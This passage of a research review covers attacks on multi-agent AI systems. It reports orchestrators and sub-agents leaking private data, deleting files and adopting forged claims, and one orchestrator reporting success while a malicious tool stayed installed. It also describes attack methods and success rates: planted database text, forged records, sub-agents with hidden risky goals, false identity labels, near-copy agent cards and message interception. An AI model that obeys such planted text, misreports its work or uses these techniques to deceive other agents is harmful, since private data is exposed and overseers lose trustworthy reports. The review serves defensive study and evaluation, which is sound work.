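| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the table's layout helped only modestly, and the size of the database made no consistent difference. Failed attacks could still do damage. Planted text in the database lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the harmless questions from at least 92% to between 62% and 78%. The errors would be a nuisance for users but might also alert them to the attack.

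Claude Sonnet 4 looks safe in the table, where the attack sent data out by email, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. It was less resistant when Naik and colleagues tested a team with no notification agent, where the attack tried to copy the private numbers into the public table. The persuasion tactics and wording were nearly the same, but the model leaked the data about once every 9 to 12 questions when the attacker knew the layout. Testing only the email route would therefore have made it look safer than it was. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training had taught it to recognise phishing emails, though they didn't test this explanation.

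The choice of model for the sub-agents mattered more than the choice of orchestrator. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed sub-agents running GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked data once every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction and hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. With the models swapped, four of the six test conditions produced no leaks, and the other two leaked at most once every 84 questions.

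Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, has access to the private data and retrieves the planted text. All five test questions concerned departments, the field that contained the attack, so ordinary use would probably trigger it less often. But the table averages strong and weak attacks, and a real attacker would choose a strong one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the largest database, attacks disguised as compliance rules needed about four questions when the attacker knew the layout, compared with an average of nine across all attacks.

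The study appeared in February 2026 but used models from 2025. Peters-Gill and colleagues later repeated the attack on a newer model, GPT-5.2, with a defence called CaMeL protecting every agent, and all five attempts failed.

### Does an orchestrator make a team safer?

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *TAMAS* that indirect prompt injection succeeded less often against a team with a central orchestrator than against teams without one, even though an orchestrator gives an attacker a single component to target. TAMAS, short for Threats and Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems, is a benchmark of 300 attacks on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Its 50 indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.4% of attempts against Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator, averaged over ten models. The average was 56.4% when agents took turns in a fixed order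 and 51.8% when each agent chose its successor.

The orchestrator's advantage may come partly from agents failing to carry out the attacks rather than recognising them. The benchmark counts refusals separately from cases in which the agents intended to carry out the task but failed. Under Magentic-One, the agents refused only 3.6% of the indirect injections, while 69% ended in failed attempts. With GPT-4o, failed attempts made up 90% of cases. A more capable model might complete more of these tasks.

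Kavathekar and colleagues also report that CrewAI's teams scored higher for safety than AutoGen's. For teams with a central orchestrator, that advantage depends on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 77 out of 100 in CrewAI and 32 in Magentic-One. The six other models tested in both settings averaged about 30 in CrewAI and 31 in Magentic-One. The toolkit alone therefore seems to be a weak predictor of an orchestrated team's safety.

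TAMAS makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice, because it adds the harmful tool to the agents' toolset and the attacker only has to persuade an agent to use it. The tools are simulated, and a language model helps judge the results. The benchmark includes no models from 2026, and its newest models were already dated when it appeared in November 2025.

### Tests on 2026 models

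Wang and Mannby tested two unmodified commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was its sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol directed the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. This arrangement is realistic because companies save money by giving routine reading to cheaper models.

Each test asked a question about a fictional event, such as who designed a treaty, with two possible answers. The correct answer was in a folder of records, where the researchers had also planted one or more forgeries. A careful reader could have noticed that the forgeries were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. Wang and Mannby counted an attack as successful if the system answered correctly without the forgeries but gave the attacker's answer with them.

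Planted commands failed in every setting tested. Forged records, which contained a false claim but no command, often worked. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, senior archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
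| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
| Codex, senior archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | 122 | Not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agents were as strong as the orchestrator, so delegation alone does not explain them. Delegation also caused no errors in either product when the folder contained no forgeries. The problem arises when a weaker model reads the evidence and the orchestrator accepts its summary.

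Claude Code's logs show part of what is lost when the orchestrator, Opus 5, relies on Haiku 4.5's reports. Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the combined forgeries itself, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned such problems in only 96. Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the 84 without a warning. The warning seemed to help, but Opus 5 still made far more mistakes with a report that included it than with the original file. For the archivist's note, a warning made no clear difference.

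Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but their results support a weaker claim. Haiku 4.5 accepted the combined forgeries 136 times alone and the team only 75 times, so the orchestrator caught many of the errors. They also emphasise that orchestrators reading alone made only two errors in 1,080 trials, but that total leaves out several forgeries in their results, including the correction notice that fooled Codex's orchestrator 172 times. A strong model helps most with forgeries that it can recognise and a weaker one can't.

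In a smaller test, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 runs, but in only one of 40 when Wang and Mannby told a checking agent that the files might be unreliable. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced successes to three, and having the orchestrator read the record itself eliminated them. These samples are too small to show which method is best. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a quick search.

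In MultiAgentDojo, a 2026 benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against undefended teams but never against GPT-5.5, a result they advise treating with caution.

Since 2025, the better models have become hard to command through planted text, but they can still be misled about the facts. Trail of Bits wrote in 2025 that more capable models showed higher attack rates, but these results suggest that this isn't a general rule. However, Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers, not malicious programs or stolen records, so their study can't show how often the March 2025 attack would work on the same products. A false answer might still lead an orchestrator to take a harmful step, but that would need separate testing.

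### Default settings, test machines and chosen tasks

Most of these experiments used default settings or small teams of agents that the researchers had built themselves. A company that requires a person to approve every program before it runs, or blocks emails to unknown addresses, could stop an attack even after it has redirected the orchestrator. Companies can also increase the risk by giving agents more access than the defaults do. An attack's success rate against a toolkit therefore doesn't apply directly to products built with it.

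Researchers also have good reason to use isolated machines and fictional data. But when an agent runs a hostile program on such a machine, they can't tell whether the program would have got past a company's antivirus software, reached anything valuable or remained unnoticed. These tests can also understate the risk, because a real office network gives an intruder places to go that a test machine lacks.

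The choice of tasks matters most when interpreting the results. In each experiment, the user's request leads the agents to the planted text. Wang and Mannby also forced the orchestrators to delegate, by removing Claude Code's file tools and by instructing Codex to delegate. The results are estimates of how often an attack works under these conditions. The risk to a user also depends on how often attackers plant such text, how often an agent reads it and how often the orchestrator delegates the reading, which none of these studies measured.

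The 3,000 runs per model in Naik and colleagues' study cover only ten attacks and five questions, so the evidence is narrower than the number of runs might suggest, and another attack might produce quite different results. Results also vary by chance. When Wang and Mannby repeated tests on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

The agent teams tested were also small. The largest team in Naik and colleagues' study had an orchestrator and four sub-agents, and each TAMAS scenario had four specialised agents. Zhang cites a company report that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. A team of that size might read far more untrusted text during one task, but it could also assign several agents to check the same claim.

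## Experiments and measurements on false agent identities

In the experiments described so far, the orchestrator knew which agents it was working with and trusted them too readily. An attacker can exploit the same trust by making one agent pass for another. Experiments from 2026 found that false labels changed which agents received work and permission to act, and that orchestrators could rarely tell a genuine agent's description from a near-copy. Cryptographic proof of identity would stop many copies, but an agent with a genuine identity can still misrepresent its abilities or follow an attacker's instructions.

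### Labels, credentials and claims

The word "identity" covers three things in this research, and they fail in different ways.

A **label** is the text that identifies an agent to the orchestrator, such as a name, a company or the model the agent runs on. Whoever controls the label can change it without changing the agent. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave sub-agents false labels to see whether orchestrators would treat them differently.

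A **credential** is something an agent can prove it holds, such as a secret cryptographic key or an access token. An impostor has to steal a credential or persuade someone to issue one. None of the experiments below involves a stolen credential, but some show problems that a valid credential would not prevent.

A **claim** is a statement about what an agent can do. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an agent card to a business card, since anyone can print one that lists them as a doctor. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mainly studied false claims. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested false labels and false claims separately.

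In the hiring example, the notification agent's name is a label, the key it uses to sign messages is a credential, and its promise to deliver only to the named recipient is a claim. The name and key could be genuine even if the promise is false.

### A risky sub-agent under a trusted name

Mao and colleagues built TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator directs four sub-agents. One of the four secretly aims to ignore the danger in the task, carry out an attack planted in it, or gain as much control as possible. The other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so all harm depends on which sub-agent it authorises to act.

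The tasks come from 30 scenarios, such as a web page with planted instructions or an add-on that hides malicious code. Each scenario has 63 versions, which combine the three risky goals with seven ways of labelling the sub-agents and three rules for how many the orchestrator must consult. The labels can be hidden, truthful or false. False labels swap the displayed models of two sub-agents, present a cheap model as a top one and vice versa, or reverse which sub-agents appear to belong to the orchestrator's own model family.

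One run shows how a false label can matter. A user asked GLM-5.2, the orchestrator, to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool that contained dangerous deletion commands. GLM-5.2 gave only an inspection task to a sub-agent from its own family that was labelled as an outsider, and it gave the job of deleting files to an outside model labelled as family. A third sub-agent checked the result only after the deletion, and GLM-5.2 reported success although the malicious tool was still installed.

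Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 16 systems. They ran every task once on each system, for 30,240 runs in total, and kept the 27,826 in which the orchestrator consulted the required number of sub-agents.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. Two experts rescored a blinded sample of 96, and a third settled their disagreements. The model matched the experts in 92.7% of cases on whether the risky sub-agent had kept control despite a contradiction. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 for that question and between 0.70 and 0.80 for the other measures. The model's scores are therefore reliable enough to reveal large differences between systems, but a gap of one or two points could easily be noise.

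### What the 72% measures

The study's most prominent result is that orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases even though another sub-agent had contradicted it. Mao and colleagues call this the captured authority rate. For each system:

captured authority rate = contradicted runs in which the orchestrator adopts or executes the risky response ÷ all contradicted runs

The rates ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in the OpenClaw harness to 100.0% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode. The 72.0% figure is the simple average of all 16 rates, so a system with few contradicted runs counts as much as one with many. The results table doesn't give the number of runs behind each rate. Elsewhere, Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, 2.7% of the valid ones, in which the risky sub-agent's authority outlasted a contradiction. Orchestrators usually failed once a contradiction had arisen, but these failures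 occurred in only a small share of valid runs.

The 72.0% also does not measure how well false labels work, because it pools runs with false, truthful and hidden labels. In one run with hidden labels and no impersonation, a sub-agent obeyed a planted instruction to delete a file. The sub-agent assigned to check its work obeyed the same instruction, and the orchestrator accepted both reports.

The orchestrator's acceptance of a risky response didn't always lead to damage either. In another run, Kimi-K3 relied mainly on the risky sub-agent's response about an unfamiliar code repository but then refused to download the repository. This helps explain why the terminal-harm scores, which rate the state of the files at the end, were much lower, between 12.6 and 42.0 out of 100. A run scores 0 only if the agents actively blocked the danger, and 20 if it ended safely because they avoided it. The scores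 therefore aren't percentages of harmful runs, and a system that averages about 20 may have done very little damage.

Mao and colleagues write that captured authority was most common in the systems with the least terminal harm, but their results only partly support this. The two Kimi models had the two highest capture rates of all 16 systems and two of the three lowest harm scores. However, Minimax-M2.5 in OpenClaw had the third-highest capture rate, 90.9%, and the worst harm score. It is safer to conclude that a low harm score doesn't show that an orchestrator weighs evidence well.

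In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of cases but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. If both percentages refer to the same set of tasks, as the wording suggests, the safer response decided the outcome in about 30% of the tasks where it was available. These figures cover only the eight systems that used OpenCode.

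### How much the labels mattered

Comparing true and false labels gives a better estimate of the effect of impersonation. The table shows the share of OpenCode tasks in which each event occurred.

| False label | What happened to the risky sub-agent | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family reversed | The orchestrator obtained its risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family reversed | It received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
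| Family reversed | Its response governed execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Models swapped | It received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Models swapped | The orchestrator adopted its response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Tier reversed | The orchestrator called it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier reversed | Its response governed execution | 14.6% | 18.5% |

False labels strongly affected which agents the orchestrator consulted, but had less effect on what it finally did. Reversing the family labels raised the risky sub-agent's control over execution by about seven percentage points, and reversing the tier labels raised it by about four. Either increase would still help an attacker, especially since changing a label takes almost no effort.

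The near-tripling in the table's first row is harder to interpret because, with true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks but adopted the risky sub-agent's response in 55.4%. The sub-agent may often have returned harmless answers despite its risky goal, but Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The design also makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the labels. Seven label settings, three goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, and each combination uses only one of four line-ups of models. Changing the labels can therefore also change the models behind them. In one published comparison, the truthfully labelled team mixed models from several companies, while the falsely labelled team consisted of four copies of Minimax-M2.5. The second team deleted a file, which could be due to the weaker models as well as the label.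 Running every label setting with every line-up would separate the effect of the labels from that of the models.

### Second opinions and late corrections

Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, orchestrators that had to consult all four sub-agents adopted unsafe advice 33.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% when they could choose how many to ask. But this requirement reduced the share of tasks in which the risk spread to the final result by only five percentage points.

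One reason is that extra responses often supported the risky one. Evidence against the risky response rose from 16.2% to 35.2% of tasks, but evidence for it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%. Several sub-agents can confirm that an add-on has the right files in the right folders without any of them reading the malicious code.

Timing made a larger difference. When all four sub-agents responded and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Of the dangerous actions that agents completed, 96.1% left lasting harm. If an orchestrator installs a program before asking for a check, the program may remain on the computer even after an accurate warning.

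Corrections from a different model family also seemed more persuasive. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response after 3.3% of these corrections, compared with 24.0% of corrections from the same family. However, persuading the orchestrator was harder in the same-family cases, because it had called the risky sub-agent first in 61.2% of them, compared with 23.6% of the different-family cases. Some of the difference may therefore come from the order of the calls.

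### Hiding, attesting and verifying

Mao and colleagues tested three defences on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses. The first replaced every name with a neutral letter and removed the names of models and companies from the responses. The second attested each sub-agent's identity, meaning the software confirmed which model was running and told the orchestrator. The third required a fresh check of the evidence before each action that would change a file.

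There were eight measures of vulnerability in each harness, so each defence could improve up to 24 results. Lower harm scores are better.

| Defence | Results improved, out of 24 | Harm in OpenCode | Harm in OpenClaw | Harm in Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 20 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest identities | 11 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Verify before acting | 14 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

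Hiding identities helped most consistently. Orchestrators missed fewer security risks and were more likely to revise their decisions. But the terminal harm score rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so better decisions by the orchestrator didn't reliably lead to safer results. Hiding identities would also be awkward for a company whose orchestrator uses model labels to send hard problems to expensive models and routine work to cheap ones.

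Attestation raised the harm score in every harness, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think that proof of identity makes the label more persuasive, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Even if they are wrong, attestation would fail to help because it correctly identifies the model, while the danger comes from the private goal that one copy of the model has received.

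Verification worked better in OpenCode and Pi than in OpenClaw, where it improved only two of the eight measures. OpenClaw's orchestrators received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks, so they had less evidence to check against. Verification also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Telling a genuine card from a copy

TrustFork's orchestrators worked with a fixed team of agents, but an orchestrator that looks for agents through A2A has to choose from descriptions, called agent cards, written by strangers. An attacker may publish a card that closely resembles a genuine one.

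Li and colleagues tested this by having a language model choose a card for a task from a set containing one original and up to ten altered copies. Each copy differed in a small detail, such as one character in the name, the version number or the web address. The attack counted as successful if the model didn't choose the original. With ten copies, the attack succeeded in about 82% of trials in travel, healthcare and finance, averaged over models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4.

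This sounds like a high success rate until one compares it with guessing. A model that picked one of 11 cards blindly would choose a copy 91% of the time. A further test varied the number of copies:

| Number of copies | Model chose a copy | Expected from a blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The models mostly did about as well as choosing at random. In another test with ten copies, a copy came first 99% of the time, which is somewhat worse than chance. Li and colleagues don't explain why this differs from their main result. The experiment shows that the models had no good way to recognise the original, which is unsurprising when the only difference might be whether the version number ends in 0 or 1. It gives little reason to think that models especially favour copies.

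The success rate also overstates how often an attacker would receive the task. Only one of the nine alterations that Li and colleagues describe changes the agent's main web address, which a real attacker would change every time. A model that chose a card with a different version number would have failed the test, but the task would still have gone to the genuine agent.

A credential could help if the orchestrator already knew the genuine company's public key, because it could then reject any copy that lacked a signature made with the matching private key. Otherwise, the attacker could sign the copy with a different key, and the signature would look equally valid.

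### False claims and flattering descriptions

The second identity attack that Li and colleagues tested was capability cloaking, in which an agent's card lists harmless functions while the agent does something else. They put one such agent into each team and counted the attack as successful if the rest of the system didn't detect it. It succeeded every time. The teams' scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

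The attack was blatant, because the researchers had told the dishonest agent to invent its results, inflate every number and add a banner stating that the data were fabricated. The system was based on the A2A project's official sample code and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. A newer model might well notice such a banner, but a real attacker wouldn't include one. The result is best read as evidence that the sample system didn't compare an agent's card with its behaviour.

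An attacker may be able to get an agent selected by rewording its description, without inventing a new ability. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, duplicated a flight-booking agent's card and changed only the wording. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 booking requests. The models chose the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time. In 89.6% of cases, they also chose a card whose description repeated the same text three times. Both cards offered the same service, so the choices did not reflect a difference in ability. This was a small student project with older models and one type of task, but it shows how ordinary marketing language could influence an orchestrator without instructing it to disobey.

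Other tests used cards that did contain instructions. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that a host model can treat text in a card as an instruction when the software places that text directly in the model's context. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to an address the attacker controlled.

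### Agent cards on the public internet

To find out what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for a card at the standard A2A location. They found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Private company registries wouldn't appear in such a search, so the count is weak evidence of how many businesses use A2A internally. But it suggests that the open market of agents that A2A makes possible was still tiny.

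Two annotators independently labeled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing these, they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text, so a dishonest agent could still have a benign card, and an agent with a suspicious card might work as promised.

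One real card, for a cryptocurrency service's agent called Einstein, shows that advertising can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. Along with ordinary boasts about accuracy, its description included the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. A person would recognise this as a sales pitch, but an orchestrator might take it as guidance on how to rank the candidates.

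Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulations of this kind into three groups:

- **Influencing selection** covers planted instructions, exaggerated rankings and text aimed at an automated security checker.
- **Misrepresenting abilities** covers false skills, skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, and harmless-looking skills that become dangerous in combination.
- **Avoiding detection** covers disguised characters, large amounts of irrelevant text, misleading addresses and missing or contradictory details.

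The low number of malicious cards is reassuring about the public web in 2026, but attackers had few orchestrators to target. That number would be a poor guide to what attackers will do if automated hiring of agents becomes common and profitable.

### Screening cards before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built SecCard, which examines a card before the orchestrator acts on it. SecCard first checks that the card has the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to detect signs such as disguised characters or suspicious addresses, and uses a separate language model to assess the meaning of the text. That model has no tools or memory, so an attacker who fools it gains no direct control over the orchestrator.

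The tests mainly measured this last step, using nine models as the judge. The researchers used the 310 real cards, 600 altered versions of 60 benign real cards, and 260 synthetic malicious or suspicious cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows five of the nine judges.

| Judge | Caught, of 28 untrustworthy real cards | Wrongly flagged, of 282 benign real cards | Caught, of 600 altered cards | Caught, of 260 synthetic cards |
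|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the altered cards, catching 97.0% while wrongly flagging one of the 60 unaltered originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be almost 9%. GPT-5.5 also flagged 39 of the 310 real cards, and 14 of those were false alarms, or 5.0% of the benign real cards. A company could review 14 cards by hand, but a large registry would have to decide whether to block flagged agents automatically, including some legitimate ones.

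Success on the synthetic cards depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small model that can run on one GPU, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Mistral Nemo did better on the real cards partly because a verdict of either suspicious or malicious counted as a catch there, whereas a malicious synthetic card required a verdict of malicious. Exaggerated rankings were among the hardest manipulations to spot, with GPT-5.5 catching 86% of the synthetic examples and Mistral Nemo 17%.

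These detection rates are for cards that were not adapted to each judge. An attacker who could repeatedly test cards against the same screening model might find wording that passes. The study also didn't test whether the undetected cards would have fooled an orchestrator, so it can't show how many successful attacks SecCard would prevent.

### What a valid signature proves

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mainly argue that verifying a card's signature and checking its meaning test different things. For example, a dishonest company could offer a notification agent whose card promises to deliver messages only to the named recipient, but the agent keeps a copy of every message for the company.

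The company signs the card with its private key, and the orchestrator checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't test whether the promise is true, so the orchestrator could verify the card and then hand over the applicants' records to a company whose promise is false.

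Signatures are still useful when an attacker breaks into an honest company's website and replaces its card. If the company keeps its private key somewhere else, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new card unless they steal the key too. Signatures don't protect an orchestrator that accepts unsigned cards.

Signatures may also encourage honesty indirectly, because a company that signs a false claim leaves evidence of who made it, and customers can then block its key or sue. This deterrent works best on established companies that have a reputation to lose. It is much weaker against someone who registers a cheap domain, signs a card with a new key and disappears after the first theft.

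Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A2ABreak* by analysing the A2A standard itself. They used language models to turn its text into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the map for attacks that would break none of the rules. They found eleven weaknesses, even assuming that every participant followed the standard completely and used all its optional protections, including signed cards. One was that an agent's owner asserts what skills it has, and the standard gives no one else a way to confirm them.

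About a quarter of the tool's candidate findings failed expert review, so the human check was essential. The remaining weaknesses are in the written standard, and a particular product may prevent the attacks with additional protections, such as a list of approved suppliers.

### Identity across a chain of agents

Under A2A, each agent authenticates only the agent that contacts it directly. If an orchestrator passes a task to a travel agent, which then calls a payment agent, the payment agent can check that the request came from the travel agent, but it can't use the protocol to verify which user started the task. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a malicious agent in the middle could collect credentials that others forward through it. They reported this problem to the maintainers of A2A, who are working with them on a fix.

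Some systems don't ask their own sub-agents for a credential and accept whatever answers at a particular point in the workflow. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that this is especially risky when a call fails and the orchestrator retries it without checking that the same agent is responding. The paper reports this pattern in 52.4% of the recorded runs examined. The figure counts opportunities for substitution, not actual attacks. To exploit one, an attacker would need enough access to put a process in the right place, which is much harder than writing a web page or an agent card.

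Another approach is to infer which model is behind a label from the agent's behaviour. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method that gives an agent errors and records the order in which it tries to repair them. When other models were told to imitate GPT-4o, methods based on writing style often misidentified them, while the behavioural method identified the underlying model with 96.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the method counted the repairs but ignored their order.

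This could expose a supplier who sells access to an expensive model but secretly uses a cheaper one. It would be less useful against the risky sub-agents in TrustFork, because in some of those teams all four sub-agents ran the same model and only one had the hidden goal.

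## Experiments on corrupted messages between agents

An orchestrator can call the intended agent and still receive a corrupted message. An attacker may have altered the message in transit, or the agent itself may have sent hostile text after reading a poisoned document. Experiments have found high attack success rates in both cases, but encryption and digital signatures address only tampering in transit.

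### Altered on the way or hostile when sent

Encryption, usually with the TLS protocol, prevents outsiders on the network from reading a message or changing it unnoticed. A signature also protects a message that passes through other machines. Hossain and colleagues note that messages between agents typically lack this kind of authentication.

When agents communicate through another company's gateway, TLS does not protect their messages from tampering by the gateway itself. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIRROR* that such a gateway legitimately decrypts each message before forwarding it, so a compromised gateway could change the text without breaking the encryption. Signatures would reveal the change, but every agent's software would then have to store and periodically replace a private key, and agent systems are prone to leaking information.

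Neither protection helps when an honest agent passes on planted text, like the false Slack notice in the hiring example. *MESA* (2026), a study of which channels between agents most need protection, notes that authentication can't show whether the sender has been compromised or whether its message is true. *PCM* (2026), a proposed message protocol, assumes that the attacker fully controls the sending agent and can submit any text for signing. In this protocol, a separate service logs the agent's tool results, so the receiver has some evidence besides the agent's own claims.

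### Intercepting one agent's messages

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) placed a hostile language model between one agent and the rest of its team, which they called an Agent-in-the-Middle attack. The interceptor could read and manipulate every message addressed to the victim agent. It had information about the team's task, but not about how the team was organised or which models it used, and it couldn't interfere with the other agents, their tools or the messages between them.

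After each exchange, the interceptor evaluated how well its last instruction had worked and wrote a new one. The tampering began on one channel, but the victim agent then spread hostile content through its own genuine messages.

The researchers tested four arrangements, using GPT-4o for all the agents by default:

- a chain of three agents, each passing its work to the next
- a tree, in which four agents worked in pairs and reported to two parents
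- a complete network of three agents that could all write to one another
- a random network of four agents

The attacker wanted the team either to refuse every request or to produce a particular output. For multiple-choice questions, that output was the letter four places after the correct answer in the alphabet. For programming tasks, it was an extra function that scanned the names of users' files. The table shows the attacker's success rates in the AutoGen toolkit on biology questions and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

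| Arrangement | Wrong letter, biology | Extra function, HumanEval | Refusal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The chain was the most vulnerable to wrong letters, probably because all the work passed through the victim agent and no agent discussed it afterwards. Agents that could discuss the question had a chance to object, and the error was easy to notice because changing an A to an E gives a letter that isn't among the four options. A plausible wrong answer might have worked more often. The program still worked with the extra function, so the other agents had less reason to reject it.

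He and colleagues conclude that arrangements with two-way discussion are more resilient, but the interceptor's position mattered as much as the arrangement. When they targeted the last speaker in the complete network instead of the second, success with wrong letters rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of one of its children raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. An attacker who could choose where to intercept would therefore succeed much more often than the table suggests. It is also unclear whether the tree or the complete network is more resilient in CAMEL, the other toolkit tested, because two of the study's tables swap their results (48.7% and 68.2%).

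The researchers also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems whose agents play roles in a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of tasks whichever role it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45–69% of tasks when it targeted the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev prescribes the goal and output of each phase of work, which limits what a corrupted message can change. The two vulnerable roles take part in the coding phase, and the attacker's function has to end up in the code.

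All these results assume that the attacker already has access to the channel, so they show how much damage an interceptor could do but not how easy it is to gain that access.

### A repeat with newer models

No official code for the attack is public, so Lun and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and tested it on Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded in every programming task under all four arrangements of agents. With CAMEL, its success rate averaged 27.5% and 37.0% on the two sets of programming tasks, compared with the 73% to 99% that He and colleagues recorded. On 707 science questions, the success rate with CAMEL ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on the arrangement, and more connections between agents did not consistently make the team safer or more vulnerable.

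Lun and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a team's robustness from its structure. They treat their exact rates only as indicative, because the rates depend on how they rebuilt the attack. But the two studies' results differ enough to make He and colleagues' advice about structure unreliable as a design rule.

Their own defence sends each message over several routes and accepts a version only if more than half the routes agree on it. If an attacker controls c of k routes, an altered message can't win as long as

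c < k/2

With five routes, the defence can tolerate two compromised ones. In the tests, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes and always succeeded when the attacker controlled more than half. This result follows from the voting rule, so it confirms that the software works as designed. The harder problem is finding routes that an attacker can't compromise together. Five routes through one provider offer no protection if the attacker controls that provider, and all the routes in the tests shared one backend.

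Another language model can instead read each message and judge whether it is safe. In MetaGPT, this check used 35 times as much model text as the voting defence, and in one CAMEL setting it blocked 44.2% of harmless outputs. However, a judge might catch hostile content from a compromised sender, which voting can't do because every route would deliver the same message.

### A request from another agent

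Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would install a program that gave an attacker control of the computer. They delivered the request in three ways. Direct injection put it in the agent's prompt. Poisoned retrieval hid it in a document that the agent looked up to answer a harmless question. In the multi-agent test, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the request. The second agent received this message exactly as the first had sent it, so a signature would not have exposed the attack.

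The first version of the paper reports that 41.2% of models failed under direct injection, 52.9% under poisoned retrieval and 82.4% when another agent made the request. These figures are shares of the 17 models tested, not of attempts, although the paper sometimes calls them success rates. Its tables give one yes or no for each model and attack route, so a model that failed once would look the same as one that failed every time.

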